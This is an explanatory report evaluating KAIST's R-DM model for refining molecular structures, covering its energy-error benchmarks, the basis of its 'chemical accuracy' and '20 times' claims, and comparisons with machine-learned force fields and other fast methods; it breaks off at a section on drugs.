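R-DM improves every coverage score in the table, but by very different amounts. It helps ETKDG most, because many of ETKDG's structures are close to a reference conformer but slightly inaccurate. GeoDiff's structures hardly improve, and about three in five still aren't within 0.25 Å of any reference after refinement. Most of these are probably in energy valleys that contain no reference conformer, and local refinement can't move them into valleys that do. A structure in such a valley counts against the score even if the valley has a real minimum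 that the search program missed or left out.

MMFF is a natural comparison for R-DM, since it also refines structures and runs in a fraction of a second. Applied to ETKDG's structures, MMFF achieves almost the same precision coverage as R-DM (85.8% against 86.1%), but R-DM finds more of the reference structures and its structures are closer to them. In the paper's first version, refining GeoDiff's structures with MMFF reduces recall from 67.3% to 59.1%, while R-DM increases it to 70.2%.

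### Energies of whole sets of conformers

For 30 of the test molecules, the team also took 50 conformers per molecule from each source and calculated each conformer's energy and HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between its highest filled and lowest empty electron levels. It then compared the average and lowest energy of each set with those of the reference conformers.

| Starting structures | Mean error in average energy, before → after R-DM (kcal/mol) | Mean error in lowest energy, before → after R-DM (kcal/mol) | Mean error in average HOMO–LUMO gap, before → after R-DM (eV) |
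|---|---|---|---|
| ETKDG | 21.293 → 1.250 | 15.187 → 0.473 | 0.370 → 0.098 |
| ETKDG, then MMFF | 6.243 → 2.066 | 7.220 → 0.712 | 0.318 → 0.117 |
| ConfGF | 38.479 → 1.924 | 3.711 → 1.235 | 0.472 → 0.124 |
| GeoDiff | 5.416 → 1.772 | 3.157 → 1.203 | 0.281 → 0.121 |

R-DM greatly reduces the error for every source. ConfGF's mean error of 38.479 kcal/mol is unusually high because a few molecules have very large errors, and with only 30 molecules, one or two such cases can change the mean considerably. Its median error is 10.723 kcal/mol, which R-DM reduces to 1.552.

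R-DM predicts the lowest energy among a molecule's conformers more accurately than their average energy. The median error in the lowest energy is between 0.16 and 0.41 kcal/mol for all four sources. An accurate lowest energy requires only one good structure of the lowest-energy conformer, whereas the average also depends on having the right mix of conformers. This probably explains why running MMFF before R-DM makes individual structures more accurate but increases the error in the average energy from 1.250 to 2.066 kcal/mol. On the same 30 molecules, it also lowers recall after refinement from 80.6% to 74.6%, so the set contains fewer of the reference conformers.

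The average energy can also be nearly right when individual conformers are wrong, because energies that are too high and too low can cancel out. On the 30 molecules, R-DM cut the energy error of ConfGF's structures by 95%, but the coverage scores in *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* show that it also reduced their recall from 72.7% to 62.0%. On the larger set of 200 molecules, R-DM increased ConfGF's recall. The team doesn't explain the difference.

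### Runs that diverged

In the GEOM-QM9 tests, R-DM made the molecule's atoms fly apart when it started from some badly distorted structures. Woo and colleagues show five examples, two starting from ETKDG structures, two from ConfGF and one from GeoDiff.

The team says this happened to only a few structures but gives no count. It omits the average matching distances that these runs would have dominated. For ConfGF on the 200 molecules, it also omits the median. A few extreme values don't normally affect a median, so the problem may have affected many of the molecules. This could happen even with few bad structures, because each molecule's score is an average over dozens or hundreds of structures and a single failure can ruin it. The team also doesn't say how it treated diverged structures when it averaged the energies.

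Other researchers report failures as a standard result. *A Benchmark for Quantum Chemistry Relaxations via Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports a divergence rate, which is the share of molecules for which the final DFT calculation fails or gives a higher energy than the starting structure, and the share of molecules that end within 1 kcal/mol of the reference energy. The best force field in that benchmark, Equiformer, diverged on 5.3% of molecules and came within 1 kcal/mol on 23.8%. These rates can't be compared with R-DM's results because the molecules and starting structures are different, but they measure how often a method fails or succeeds, which a mean or median error doesn't. Woo and colleagues publish neither rate for R-DM. Their QM9 median shows only that at least half of the molecules are within 1 kcal/mol.

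A quick MMFF relaxation before R-DM seems to prevent the worst failures. When ETKDG structures were relaxed with MMFF first, the team could report every average for both the 200-molecule and 30-molecule sets, which suggests that none of those runs diverged.

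## Do the results support the claims of chemical accuracy and 20-fold improvement?

R-DM's median and mean energy errors on QM9 are both below 1 kcal/mol, which meets the threshold for chemical accuracy as Woo and colleagues use the term. KAIST's claim that R-DM is up to 20 times as accurate as existing AI models is harder to defend. In the paper's direct comparisons with other models that relax molecules, R-DM's advantage in energy is at most 4.6-fold, and it has no advantage over the only outside model.

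### Where the threshold comes from

Woo and colleagues write that they began by asking what makes a molecular structure accurate. They decided to judge accuracy by the structure's energy and adopted the customary limit of 1 kcal/mol, which chemists had originally set for a different quantity.

Curtiss and Pople, in *Recent Advances in Computational Thermochemistry and Challenges for the Future*, date the goal of chemical accuracy to the early 1970s, when quantum-chemical calculations on molecules became routine. The aim was to predict heats of formation, bond energies and other thermochemical data that laboratories measure. A typical experiment has an error of about 1 kcal/mol, so a calculation that accurate can replace a measurement. Hartree–Fock theory, the usual method of the 1970s, gave bond energies that were wrong by up to 100 kcal/mol.

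John Pople, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, helped close the gap with composite methods, which combine several faster calculations to estimate the result of one that would take too long. His group's G2 method had an average error of 1.2 kcal/mol on a set of very small molecules, but its error was 3.9 kcal/mol for benzene's heat of formation and 7.1 kcal/mol for silicon tetrafluoride's. Its successor, G3, had an average error of 1.01 kcal/mol over 299 measured energies.

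R-DM's |Δ*E*| is the energy that a molecule gains, according to one DFT method, because its atoms are slightly out of place. It involves no measurements, and it is much easier to get right than a heat of formation, which depends on the strength of every bond in the molecule. DFT gets bond strengths somewhat wrong, but |Δ*E*| compares two structures with the same bonds, so most of that error cancels out.

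Such a cancellation happens automatically in R-DM's tests, but chemists sometimes arrange one. Curtiss and Pople describe choosing reactions that have the same number of each type of bond before and after, so that even a moderately accurate method can give good energies.

The paper's supplement uses the term even more loosely. It describes a median RMSD of about 0.03 Å as "confirming chemical accuracy", although RMSD doesn't measure energy and the paper's main argument is that it is a poor guide to energy.

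### How accurate is the DFT behind QM9?

QM9's structures and energies were calculated using B3LYP with 6-31G(2df,p), a set of mathematical functions for describing electrons. The dataset's makers checked this combination on atomisation enthalpies, the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms. Molecules rarely split this way in reality, but *Machine Learning Applications for Chemical Reactions* explains that the difference between the atomisation energies of a reaction's starting materials and products gives the reaction energy.

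*QM-sym, a symmetrized quantum chemistry database of 135 kilo molecules* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the results beside those for its own dataset. QM9's B3LYP values differed from those of three composite methods by an average of 4.5 to 5.0 kcal/mol, and by 13 to 16 kcal/mol in the worst cases. One of the three was G4MP2, a later relative of G3. G4MP2 is about as accurate as experiment, with an error of 0.79 kcal/mol according to *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry*, so most of the disagreement must come from B3LYP.

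A chemist who used B3LYP to predict a heat of formation would be off by roughly 5 kcal/mol, about 28 times R-DM's median error of 0.177 kcal/mol. The total error would therefore be about the same whether the structure came from R-DM or from a full DFT optimisation, and neither prediction would have chemical accuracy in the original sense of the term.

Most of the 5 kcal/mol comes from the strengths of bonds rather than the positions of atoms, so it doesn't count against R-DM's structures. The energy due to B3LYP's own errors in position is a more useful comparison. Its bond lengths for small organic molecules are typically wrong by 0.005 to 0.01 Å. If each of the about 17 bonds in a typical QM9 molecule had the spring constant of ethane's carbon–carbon bond, errors of that size would raise the energy by a total of 0.1 to 0.5 kcal/mol.

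R-DM's median error is inside that range, so by this rough estimate its structure for a typical QM9 molecule is about as close to B3LYP's as B3LYP's is to the real molecule. KAIST's description of the errors as "nearly indistinguishable" from quantum-mechanical calculation is reasonable for typical molecules, but not for the minority with much larger errors.

R-DM could also help with chemical accuracy in the original sense. Kim, Park and Choi (2019), in *Energy refinement and analysis of structures in the QM9 database*, recalculated QM9's 134,000 molecules with G4MP2. (This is Hyungjun Kim, who isn't on the R-DM team.) G4MP2 first optimises the structure with the same B3LYP method as QM9, then keeps the atoms fixed and runs four other calculations to get a more accurate energy.

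If R-DM replaced the first step, its structural error would add to the 0.79 kcal/mol error that G4MP2 already has. An extra 0.177 kcal/mol would be tolerable for most purposes, but R-DM's mean error of 0.806 kcal/mol is as large as G4MP2's entire error. Woo and colleagues don't report trying this replacement.

The recalculation also shows that QM9 is a sound benchmark, because nearly all of its reference structures are at local minima of the B3LYP energy. When Hyungjun Kim's group optimised every structure again with a newer version of the same program, this energy changed by more than 1 kcal/mol in only 23 molecules.

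### Which results meet the threshold?

The other two datasets lack this advantage. QM7-X's reference structures come from DFTB3, a fast approximate method, but its energies come from PBE0, so the structures lie on a slope of the PBE0 energy surface. At the bottom of a valley, moving the atoms a small distance *d* in any direction raises the energy in proportion to *d*², whereas on a slope the energy rises or falls roughly in proportion to *d*.

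As a result, |Δ*E*| on QM7-X is no longer a reliable measure of error. A structure can score almost zero by luck if a stretched bond raises the energy by as much as a move downhill on the PBE0 energy surface lowers it. R-DM's median of 0.277 kcal/mol shows that it reproduces DFTB3 structures closely, but not that it gets within 0.277 kcal/mol of a PBE0 minimum.

GEOM-QM9 has a similar mismatch. Its structures are GFN2-xTB minima, but Woo and colleagues calculated the conformers' energies with another quantum-chemistry program, PSI4, on its default settings.

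R-DM mostly misses the chemical accuracy threshold of 1 kcal/mol for the average energy of a molecule's conformers. After refinement, the mean error is above the threshold for all four sources of starting structures. The median error is 0.501 kcal/mol for structures from ETKDG, 1.004 for GeoDiff and about 1.6 for the other two. Woo and colleagues say that the ETKDG results are "approaching" chemical accuracy, which is fair.

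Whether E-DM also has chemical accuracy depends on the average used. It does by the median, with errors of 0.816 kcal/mol on QM9 and 0.610 on QM7-X. Curtiss and Pople judged their methods by the mean, which is stricter. By that measure, only R-DM has chemical accuracy on QM9, with an error of 0.806 kcal/mol compared with 1.560 for E-DM. This is the best evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract.

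Curtiss and Pople wrote that the largest errors of the G2 method were too big for full confidence in it, even though its average error was under 2 kcal/mol. Woo and colleagues don't report the largest error for R-DM.

At room temperature, an energy error of 0.177 kcal/mol changes the calculated ratio of two conformers by about a third, and an error of 0.806 kcal/mol changes it nearly fourfold. In practice, a chemist would refine both conformers with R-DM, and the errors would partly cancel in the energy difference because small errors in structure always raise the energy.

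### Twenty times more accurate than what?

The paper does contain the phrase "greater than 20×". It refers to the median energy error of the MMFF structures before and after R-DM refines them:

$$\frac{4.215}{0.177} = 23.8$$

MMFF is a classical force field, not an AI model. Woo and colleagues warn against treating the 20-fold figure as a head-to-head comparison with MMFF, because MMFF was not designed to match DFT and only supplies the starting structures here. By the same measure, E-DM improves those structures about fivefold.

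The improvement over the starting structure also depends on how large the starting error was. On QM7-X, where the starting structures have a median error of 51.8 kcal/mol, R-DM reduces the error 187-fold, MoreRed-JT 193-fold and E-DM 85-fold. Yet R-DM's final error is larger on QM7-X than on QM9.

A claim about existing AI models needs the ratio of their errors to R-DM's:

| R-DM compared with | Test | Ratio of median energy errors | Ratio of mean energy errors |
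|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF starting structures | QM9 | 23.8 | 9.2 |
| E-DM | QM9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| E-DM | QM7-X | 2.2 | not given |
| MoreRed-JT | QM7-X | 0.97 | not given |
| ConfGF's structures before refinement | GEOM-QM9, average energy | 6.9 | 20.0 |
| GeoDiff's structures before refinement | GEOM-QM9, average energy | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The E-DM rows compare R-DM with a baseline that the same team built, and a better-tuned Cartesian model might narrow the gap.

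The tests include only one relaxation model from another group, MoreRed-JT. R-DM's median error is 3% larger than MoreRed-JT's, but its first-quartile error (a quarter of its structures have smaller errors) is nearly half of MoreRed-JT's. R-DM's errors are also more spread out, so it seems to do better on the easier molecules and worse on some of the harder ones.

Woo and colleagues attribute the spread to the metric's weakness at dihedral angles near 0° and 180°. These angles are deliberately distorted in QM7-X, whereas MMFF usually gets them nearly right, which would explain why the problem is less visible on QM9.

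Refining ConfGF's conformers with R-DM reduces the mean error in their average energy 20-fold, the largest reduction for any AI model in the paper's tables. Some reductions for ETKDG are larger, up to 77-fold, but ETKDG isn't an AI model. The ConfGF result fits KAIST's wording, "up to 20 times" and "existing AI models", better than the MMFF figure does. KAIST doesn't show its calculation, so either could be the source.

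If the 20-fold improvement is relative to ConfGF, the claim has very little support. R-DM started from ConfGF's output, so the ratio measures how much refinement improves that output, not how the two methods compare on the same task. A few of the 30 molecules also inflated the mean, and by the median the improvement is 6.9-fold. For GeoDiff, which is only a year newer than ConfGF, the improvement is about threefold at most.

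The results support a more modest claim, that R-DM's energy errors on QM9 are about a fifth to a half as large as those of a similar model that works in Cartesian space.

### Was R-DM the first, or the best?

KAIST also ranked R-DM above other AI methods for predicting molecular structures. Lab Online's *This AI model judges molecular stability on its own, researchers say* (2026) reports "the world's highest level of performance", while Asia Business Daily reports "a world-class level", which is a much weaker claim. The two phrases are probably translations of the same stock Korean phrase.

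The paper's revised introduction says that chemical accuracy was out of reach "until very recently" and credits three other denoising models, ET-Flow, React-OT and MoreRed, with reaching it on standard tests, so the paper doesn't claim to be first. The three models did different things, and only MoreRed's result is close to R-DM's.

ET-Flow generates conformers from scratch. Its paper, *ET-Flow* (2024), appeared a month before the first R-DM preprint and reports median errors of 0.18 kcal/mol in the energy of a molecule's set of conformers and 0.02 kcal/mol in the lowest energy. Both errors are lower than any of R-DM's for sets of conformers, but ET-Flow's test was easier in two ways.

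ET-Flow's developers relaxed the conformers with GFN2-xTB before calculating the energies, and R-DM is meant to do that kind of relaxation itself. Their figures therefore show mainly that ET-Flow's conformers relax to the right energy minima. They also weighted each conformer by its expected share of the population at a given temperature, so high-energy conformers hardly counted. The R-DM team used an ordinary average, which counts all conformers equally.

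React-OT, which Chenru Duan and colleagues published in 2025, predicts transition states, a task that R-DM doesn't attempt. Its median error in the height of the energy barrier was 1.06 kcal/mol. Training it first on a large set of calculations that need less computing power reduced this by about a quarter, to a little below 1 kcal/mol.

MoreRed is the real precedent, because it relaxes a given structure as R-DM does. The Berlin group published it in 2024, before R-DM's first preprint, but had checked the energies of only 100 test cases. The R-DM team's much larger test of MoreRed-JT strengthens the case for it. If a median below 1 kcal/mol on QM7-X counts as chemical accuracy for R-DM, it also counts for MoreRed, which reached it first.

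Unlike these models, R-DM has a published mean error below 1 kcal/mol over thousands of molecules, with structures and energies from the same DFT method. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't establish that R-DM performs at the world's highest level. The other models haven't been put through the same test, and Woo and colleagues didn't test any machine-learned force fields, the other main kind of AI model for this job.

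### Did the model understand chemistry?

In the announcement, Woo Youn Kim said that AI had understood the principles of chemistry and had "judged molecular stability on its own". KAIST said that earlier models only imitate the shapes of molecules, while R-DM accounts for their energy and internal forces.

R-DM's measure of distance correlates fairly reliably with energy, so moving a molecule back toward its stable structure should usually lower its energy. Woo and colleagues therefore expect the vectors the network predicts to resemble the real forces more closely, at least near the energy minimum.

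The rule that short distances matter most comes from Zhu, Thompson and Martínez's formula, which the R-DM team built into the training, and not from anything the network learned. The paper calls the rule an "inductive bias", meaning an assumption that the designers put in before training. It also states that R-DM, unlike a machine-learned force field, doesn't explicitly learn the potential energy surface.

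Training uses no energies or forces. DFT energies affect the result indirectly, because the training structures come from DFT searches for points where the forces vanish. Training includes no check that the forces do vanish there.

Suppose someone lengthened every carbon–carbon bond in the training set by 0.1 Å. Each stretched bond would raise a molecule's energy by around 3 kcal/mol. R-DM would learn to produce the stretched molecules, and nothing in its training would penalize the error. The metric wouldn't prevent it either, because its formula doesn't favor any particular bond length.

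*Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction* retrained MoreRed in a milder version of this experiment, and the model's outputs followed the new training structures.

"Judged molecular stability" is the least accurate part of the statement. R-DM outputs no energy, so it can't rank two conformers by stability. It also wasn't the first AI model to take energy into account. Researchers have trained machine-learned force fields on quantum-chemical energies since at least 2007, and the paper's introduction describes these force fields.

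Woo and colleagues also give little direct evidence that R-DM moves molecular structures downhill in energy. They don't publish the energy at each step of the model's own refinements, which would show how often the energy falls.

The news coverage didn't go into these questions. On the day of the announcement, Asia Business Daily reported as fact that experiments had shown R-DM to be over 20 times as accurate as existing AI models, and that it had learned a fundamental principle of chemistry on its own. Two months later, Lab Online was more careful and attributed nearly every claim to the researchers, including the one in its headline. Neither article quotes a chemist from outside the team, gives an energy error in kcal/mol, or names any of the AI models that R-DM reportedly outperformed.

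## How does R-DM compare with other fast methods in 2026?

The main alternative to R-DM is the machine-learned force field, a kind of AI model that Woo and colleagues left out of their tests. Its inputs are the element and position of every atom and, in newer models, the total charge and the number of unpaired electrons. The model predicts an energy, and the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. An ordinary optimiser then moves the atoms along these forces, as in a DFT optimisation, but each round takes a fraction of a second. Some force fields predict the forces directly, which is faster, but those forces may not be the slope of any energy.

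A force field also provides an energy that chemists can use to rank conformers, which R-DM doesn't. An optimiser using a force field can stop when the forces are close to zero. R-DM usually runs for a fixed number of steps, and its output doesn't show whether the forces have vanished.

However, optimisation with a force field stops when the forces it predicts are close to zero, so two models can both meet their own stopping criteria when only one of them agrees with DFT. *Machine Learning Hamiltonians are Accurate Energy-Force Predictors* (2026) therefore recalculates the forces with DFT at the structures where the optimiser stopped.

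### Force fields trained on 100 million calculations

Some of the strongest force fields come from Meta. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 140 million DFT calculations, which took 6.6 billion core-hours. It covers 83 elements and structures of up to 350 atoms, with an average of 50. R-DM's main training set, QM9, has five elements and about 18 atoms per molecule. OMol25 also uses ωB97M-V, a more accurate kind of DFT than QM9's B3LYP.

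Meta's UMA models train on OMol25 and four other datasets covering crystals, catalyst surfaces and porous materials. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 500 million structures. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure. The newest small model, UMA-S-1.2, dates from March 2026 and uses 6 million parameters.

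To test relaxation, Levine and colleagues optimised families of conformers with DFT and with each force field, and paired the two sets of results to minimise the total RMSD. UMA-M-1.1's conformers differed from the DFT ones by 0.02 Å on average, and UMA-S-1.2's by 0.03 Å. The mean error in conformer energy, measured relative to the most stable conformer, was 0.06 kcal/mol for UMA-M-1.1 and 0.09 kcal/mol for UMA-S-1.2.

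R-DM's RMSD on QM9 has a median of 0.031 Å and a mean of 0.104 Å. UMA's averages look better and cover a wider range of chemistry, but the way its structures are paired with reference structures can understate the error. If one structure relaxes into a neighbouring energy minimum and another relaxes out of it, the pairing can swap their reference structures.

A force field's accuracy on fixed structures is a poor predictor of how well it relaxes them. GemNet-OC, another network that Levine's team trained on OMol25, has a lower energy error than UMA-M-1.1 on molecular formulas absent from training (0.80 versus 1.38 kcal/mol). But its relaxed conformers are 0.18 Å from the DFT ones, nine times as far as UMA-M-1.1's.

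The same models do much worse when the number of electrons or their spins change. UMA-M-1.1's mean error is 3.15 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron and 7.73 kcal/mol for the energy gap between spin states.

Force fields have continued to improve. The largest version of the model in *DPA4* (2026) has a mean energy error of 0.92 kcal/mol on unfamiliar formulas in OMol25. Training it took the equivalent of 8,829 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. *AceFF* (2026) compares force fields on 62 molecules as they rotate about a bond, and finds that UMA-S-1.2 and OrbMol are the most accurate. The same test would be useful for R-DM, because its metric is weak at some rotation angles.

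Force fields can also give wrong results when the starting structure is poor. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Force Fields for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) relaxes molecular crystals both directly and after a quick classical relaxation. Most crystals reached the same energy both ways, but UMA and another model, MACE, had large exceptions, including a 25 kcal/mol difference for MACE. The two results from a third model, MACE-OFF, never differed by more than 1.3 kcal/mol, and the study recommends it over UMA for crude starting structures.

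### Does R-DM need less data?

Woo and colleagues describe force fields and R-DM as complementary. They say a force field emulates the physical forces, which makes it powerful for both simulating motion and relaxation, while R-DM uses geometry to achieve "data-efficient optimization". R-DM trains only on final structures, without energies or forces. The team doesn't test the claim of data efficiency by training a force field for comparison or by varying the amount of data.

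R-DM's training data took less computing to produce than OMol25. By the team's timings, optimising 100,000 QM9 molecules from MMFF structures takes about 130,000 core-hours, or 1/50,000 of the OMol25 total. Most of that gap comes from OMol25's greater breadth, larger molecules and more demanding DFT, so it is weak evidence of how much data each method needs for the same job.

DFT also calculates forces while optimising each molecule to its final structure. In the R-DM team's runs from MMFF structures, it did so an average of 9.1 times per molecule. Optimising 100,000 molecules this way therefore produces 100,000 training examples for R-DM and about 910,000 for a force field. Each force-field example includes an energy and three force components per atom. Many of these examples are near-duplicates, but they require no extra DFT.

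R-DM can't easily use these intermediate structures. *Self-Conditioned Denoising for Atomistic Representation Learning* (2026) explains that standard denoising gains little from structures away from equilibrium, because the vector that removes the noise there is unlikely to resemble the real force. Pretraining with standard denoising usually works less well than pretraining on energies and forces.

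R-DM saves force calculations when a dataset doesn't include forces. QM9, for example, has final structures and their energies but not the steps that led to them, and R-DM can train on it as it is. Levine and colleagues had to recalculate several older datasets, partly because forces were missing. Doing this for QM9 would take fairly little computing time, however. One force calculation on a distorted version of each molecule would add about 11% to the computing time of the original optimisations, if they took as long as the R-DM team's. Newer collections such as GOLF, ∇²DFT and PubChemQCR keep the whole path of each optimisation.

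*High-order tensor neural network for iteration-free structure relaxation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that, like R-DM, is trained without forces. It learns from pairs of unrelaxed and relaxed crystals and catalysts, and predicts the relaxed structure in a single pass.

R-DM could still learn more from the same DFT calculations than a force field does. The Berlin group's 2024 results with MoreRed suggest this, although MoreRed's reference structures weren't DFT minima. But a chemist who is satisfied with ωB97M-V structures doesn't need any new training data, because Meta has released the trained UMA models. Data efficiency matters most to someone who needs the minima of a different quantum-chemical method.

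### Faster DFT

Jeheon Woo, R-DM's first author, has since worked on speeding up DFT itself. *Transformer-inspired architectures make machine-learned electron densities accurate and transferable*, from October 2026, uses a neural network to predict a molecule's electron density. The network starts with the sum of the separate atoms' densities and refines it as if it were a three-dimensional image. The DFT program then solves for the electrons' states once, without the usual SCF loop. The results include energies, forces and electron levels.

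Woo trained two such networks on the densities of 123,835 QM9 molecules and used them to relax 200 others from MMFF structures. The optimisations took about 16 steps, the same as with full DFT. The final structures differed by a median of 0.002 to 0.005 Å from those full DFT reached from the same starting structures, and at least 97% were within 0.1 Å.

R-DM's median on QM9 is at least six times as large as Woo's, but its test was harder. R-DM's test included molecules whose starting structures were in the wrong energy valley, while Woo's excluded most of these and compared each result with the minimum that DFT found from the same starting structure. The reference method also differs (PBE instead of B3LYP).

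The density method is slower than R-DM because every step still needs a quantum-chemical calculation. In the R-DM team's DFT runs, each force calculation took about 10 SCF cycles, so cutting these to one could save at most about 90% of the time per step. The density method also made large energy errors, between 7 and 415 kcal/mol, on two of the 10,000 test molecules. Both had a very small gap between filled and empty electron levels.

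Another way to save time is to improve the optimiser so that it needs fewer force calculations. In *Optimizing the Optimizer*, Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this. They started with Sella, which needed the fewest force calculations of the 27 optimiser configurations they tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each spent 66 hours rewriting Sella's code. An edit was kept only if it reduced the number of force calculations on both the training and the validation molecules, without raising the average energy at which the optimiser stopped.

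The search used GFN2-xTB because DFT would have taken too long. On molecules outside the search, the two resulting optimisers needed the following share of Sella's force calculations:

| Test set | Claude Fable 5.1's version | GPT-6 Astra's version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 drug-like molecules | 73% | 81% |
| 673 pairs of linked amino acids | 65% | 78% |
| 475 amino acids with a second molecule | 70% | 93% |
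| 100 drug-like molecules in water | 40% | 119% |

(Averages per molecule, with GFN2-xTB.)

The improvement also held with DFT, where the better version needed 40% to 77% as many force calculations as Sella. This version requires no training data from the user and still finds a true DFT minimum.

R-DM provides a better starting structure for DFT optimisation, and the new optimisers make the optimisation itself more efficient, so a chemist could use both. The savings wouldn't multiply, because DFT needs a median of only three force calculations after R-DM, including the final check. If the new optimiser saved as much on QM9 as in the DFT tests, the median from an MMFF start would fall from eight force calculations to between three and six without R-DM. This is only a rough estimate, because the R-DM team used a different optimiser and much smaller molecules than the DFT tests did.

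### A single-pass rival

GeoOpt-Net has almost the same purpose as R-DM, but it corrects an MMFF structure in one pass instead of R-DM's 16 or 128 steps. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe it in *A Cross-Domain Graph Learning Protocol for Single-Step Molecular Geometry Refinement* (2026). They trained it first on about 290,000 molecules from QM9 and a similar dataset, then on 180,000 structures calculated with B3LYP and a larger basis set.

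On 1,000 drug-like molecules outside the training data, GeoOpt-Net's energy error was 0.062 kcal/mol, while UMA's errors were typically several kcal/mol. This comparison is unfair to UMA because the reference structures come from B3LYP, while UMA reproduces ωB97M-V. Unlike plain B3LYP, ωB97M-V includes the weak attraction between distant parts of a molecule, so a flexible molecule can fold differently under the two methods. In three examples, UMA's structures are 0.6 to 1.1 Å from the references, which suggests different conformers rather than small errors in bonds.

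GeoOpt-Net's results are hard to reconcile with each other. Its most common RMSD is about 0.0001 Å. An error of that size in the length of a carbon–carbon bond produces a force of only 0.06 kcal/mol per ångström, about a ninth of the usual limit for a finished DFT optimisation. Yet 60% of GeoOpt-Net's structures exceed that limit.

### Generators that aim for low energy

The newest generators produce structures that need less relaxation afterwards. *VEDA* (Zhang, Bi and Song, 2026) generates whole new molecules, including their elements. At each step it adds extra noise and then removes it, which helps the atoms escape from shallow energy minima. Relaxing its structures with GFN2-xTB lowered their energy by a median of 1.72 kcal/mol, compared with 32.3 for SemlaFlow, an earlier model with the same type of network.

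Nahual, from November 2026, handles both text and atoms in one model with 1.6 billion parameters. A user can ask in words for a molecule's conformers, a crystal structure or a transition state. Cheng, Müller and colleagues (*Nahual*, 2026) trained it on 12 such tasks. For drug-like molecules, it finds a median of 95.4% of the reference conformers, compared with 92.3% for a specialised model. On transition states, it performs about as well as TSDiff, the KAIST group's earlier model, but worse than React-OT.

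Nahual's coverage isn't directly comparable with R-DM's 66% to 71% on GEOM-QM9. Nahual's figure is far higher, but a conformer counted as found if a generated structure was within 0.75 Å of it, compared with 0.25 Å for R-DM. The molecules also differ, and Nahual's figure is a median while R-DM's are means.

*Quotient-Space Diffusion Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved on ET-Flow by 9% to 23% on GEOM-QM9 and a set of drug-like molecules. Its network doesn't have to learn to rotate the whole molecule, a movement that leaves the structure unchanged. R-DM's metric also ignores these rotations.

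*Generative Pseudo-Force Fields for Molecular Generation* (2026) presents a newer generator and names R-DM and MoreRed as its closest precedents. The generator's network, like R-DM's, doesn't receive the noise level, but unlike R-DM, the generator works in ordinary Cartesian space.

### Energy figures that measure different things

The published energy figures for these methods range over a factor of about 2,000, mostly because they answer different questions:

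| Method | Energy figure (kcal/mol) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| R-DM | 0.177 (median) | B3LYP energy of a refined QM9 structure, against the reference structure |
| GeoOpt-Net | 0.062 (type of average not given) | The same for drug-like molecules, with a larger set of functions |
| UMA-M-1.1 | 0.06 (mean) | The model's own energy gaps between conformers, against ωB97M-V's |
| Learned densities | 0.0008 (median, better network) | PBE energy of a fixed structure, against full DFT |
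| VEDA | 1.72 (median) | Energy lost when GFN2-xTB relaxes a generated molecule |

Only the figures for R-DM and GeoOpt-Net measure the same kind of error, and they come from different molecules. The learned-density figure doesn't measure structural error. VEDA's figure doesn't use a reference structure, so a molecule that relaxes into a high-energy, unimportant local minimum can still score well.

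### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same starting structures, built from scratch with ETKDG and MMFF, of molecules that none of them had trained on. Some should be badly distorted, because both R-DM and force fields can fail on those. DFT would then optimise each starting structure, and the main score would be the energy left over:

$$\Delta E_{\text{res}} = E_{\text{DFT}}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{model}}) - E_{\text{DFT}}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{DFT}})$$

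Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{DFT}}$ is the minimum that DFT reaches from the same starting structure. Keeping the sign of the energy difference shows when a model has found a lower-energy minimum than DFT did, which R-DM's |Δ*E*| counts as an error.

*Machine Learning Hamiltonians are Accurate Energy-Force Predictors* reports this residual energy and the share of molecules that end within 1 kcal/mol. Tsypin and colleagues count every failed or unfinished run and report the energy drop as a fraction of the reference optimiser's drop. This fraction is less useful for comparing R-DM with other models because the same fraction can leave different errors, depending on the starting structure. Recovering 99% of the drop leaves an error of 0.04 kcal/mol from a typical MMFF structure in QM9, but 0.5 kcal/mol from a typical distorted structure in QM7-X.

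Choosing a DFT method for the reference structures is harder, because UMA reproduces ωB97M-V and R-DM reproduces B3LYP, so either choice would favour one of them. A chemist could retrain R-DM on ωB97M-V structures from OMol25, which includes optimisations of molecules from GEOM. Comparing the retrained model with UMA would show which method gives better structures.

A test of data efficiency should train R-DM and the force field on the same set of DFT optimisations, using the same type of network. R-DM would learn from only the final structures, and the force field from every step. If R-DM were still more accurate, its Riemannian geometry would be making up for the discarded forces.

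A fair comparison must also weigh accuracy against time on the same hardware. R-DM takes 0.07 seconds per QM9 molecule with 16 steps on ordinary processors. UMA-S-1.2 can evaluate a 1,000-atom system 24 times a second on an H100. If its speed depended only on the total number of atoms, it could relax a QM9-sized molecule in about 0.02 seconds, assuming 29 steps, Sella's average on its training molecules. R-DM therefore has no obvious speed advantage, although an H100 costs far more than the processors R-DM ran on.

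Nobody appears to have published a test that compares R-DM with a machine-learned force field on the same relaxations. The closest are the Berlin group's test of MoreRed against a force field and the comparison of GeoOpt-Net with UMA. The DFT work wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since at the R-DM team's speeds, reference optimisations for 1,000 QM9-sized molecules would take about two weeks on four processor cores.

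## Can R-DM be used for drugs, batteries, catalysts and chemical accidents?

KAIST's announcement named all four uses, but the paper reports no tests of R-DM on any of them. Woo and colleagues tested it on neutral organic molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen. The tests covered seven elements: hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, sulphur and chlorine. No single version of the model was trained on all seven, because the QM9 dataset has no sulphur or chlorine and the QM7-X dataset has no fluorine.

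Of the four uses, drugs are closest to what the team tested. Using R-DM for batteries and catalysts would require new training data and changes to the model. Chemical accidents involve reactions, and R-DM was not trained on the structures that molecules pass through as they react.

### Drugs

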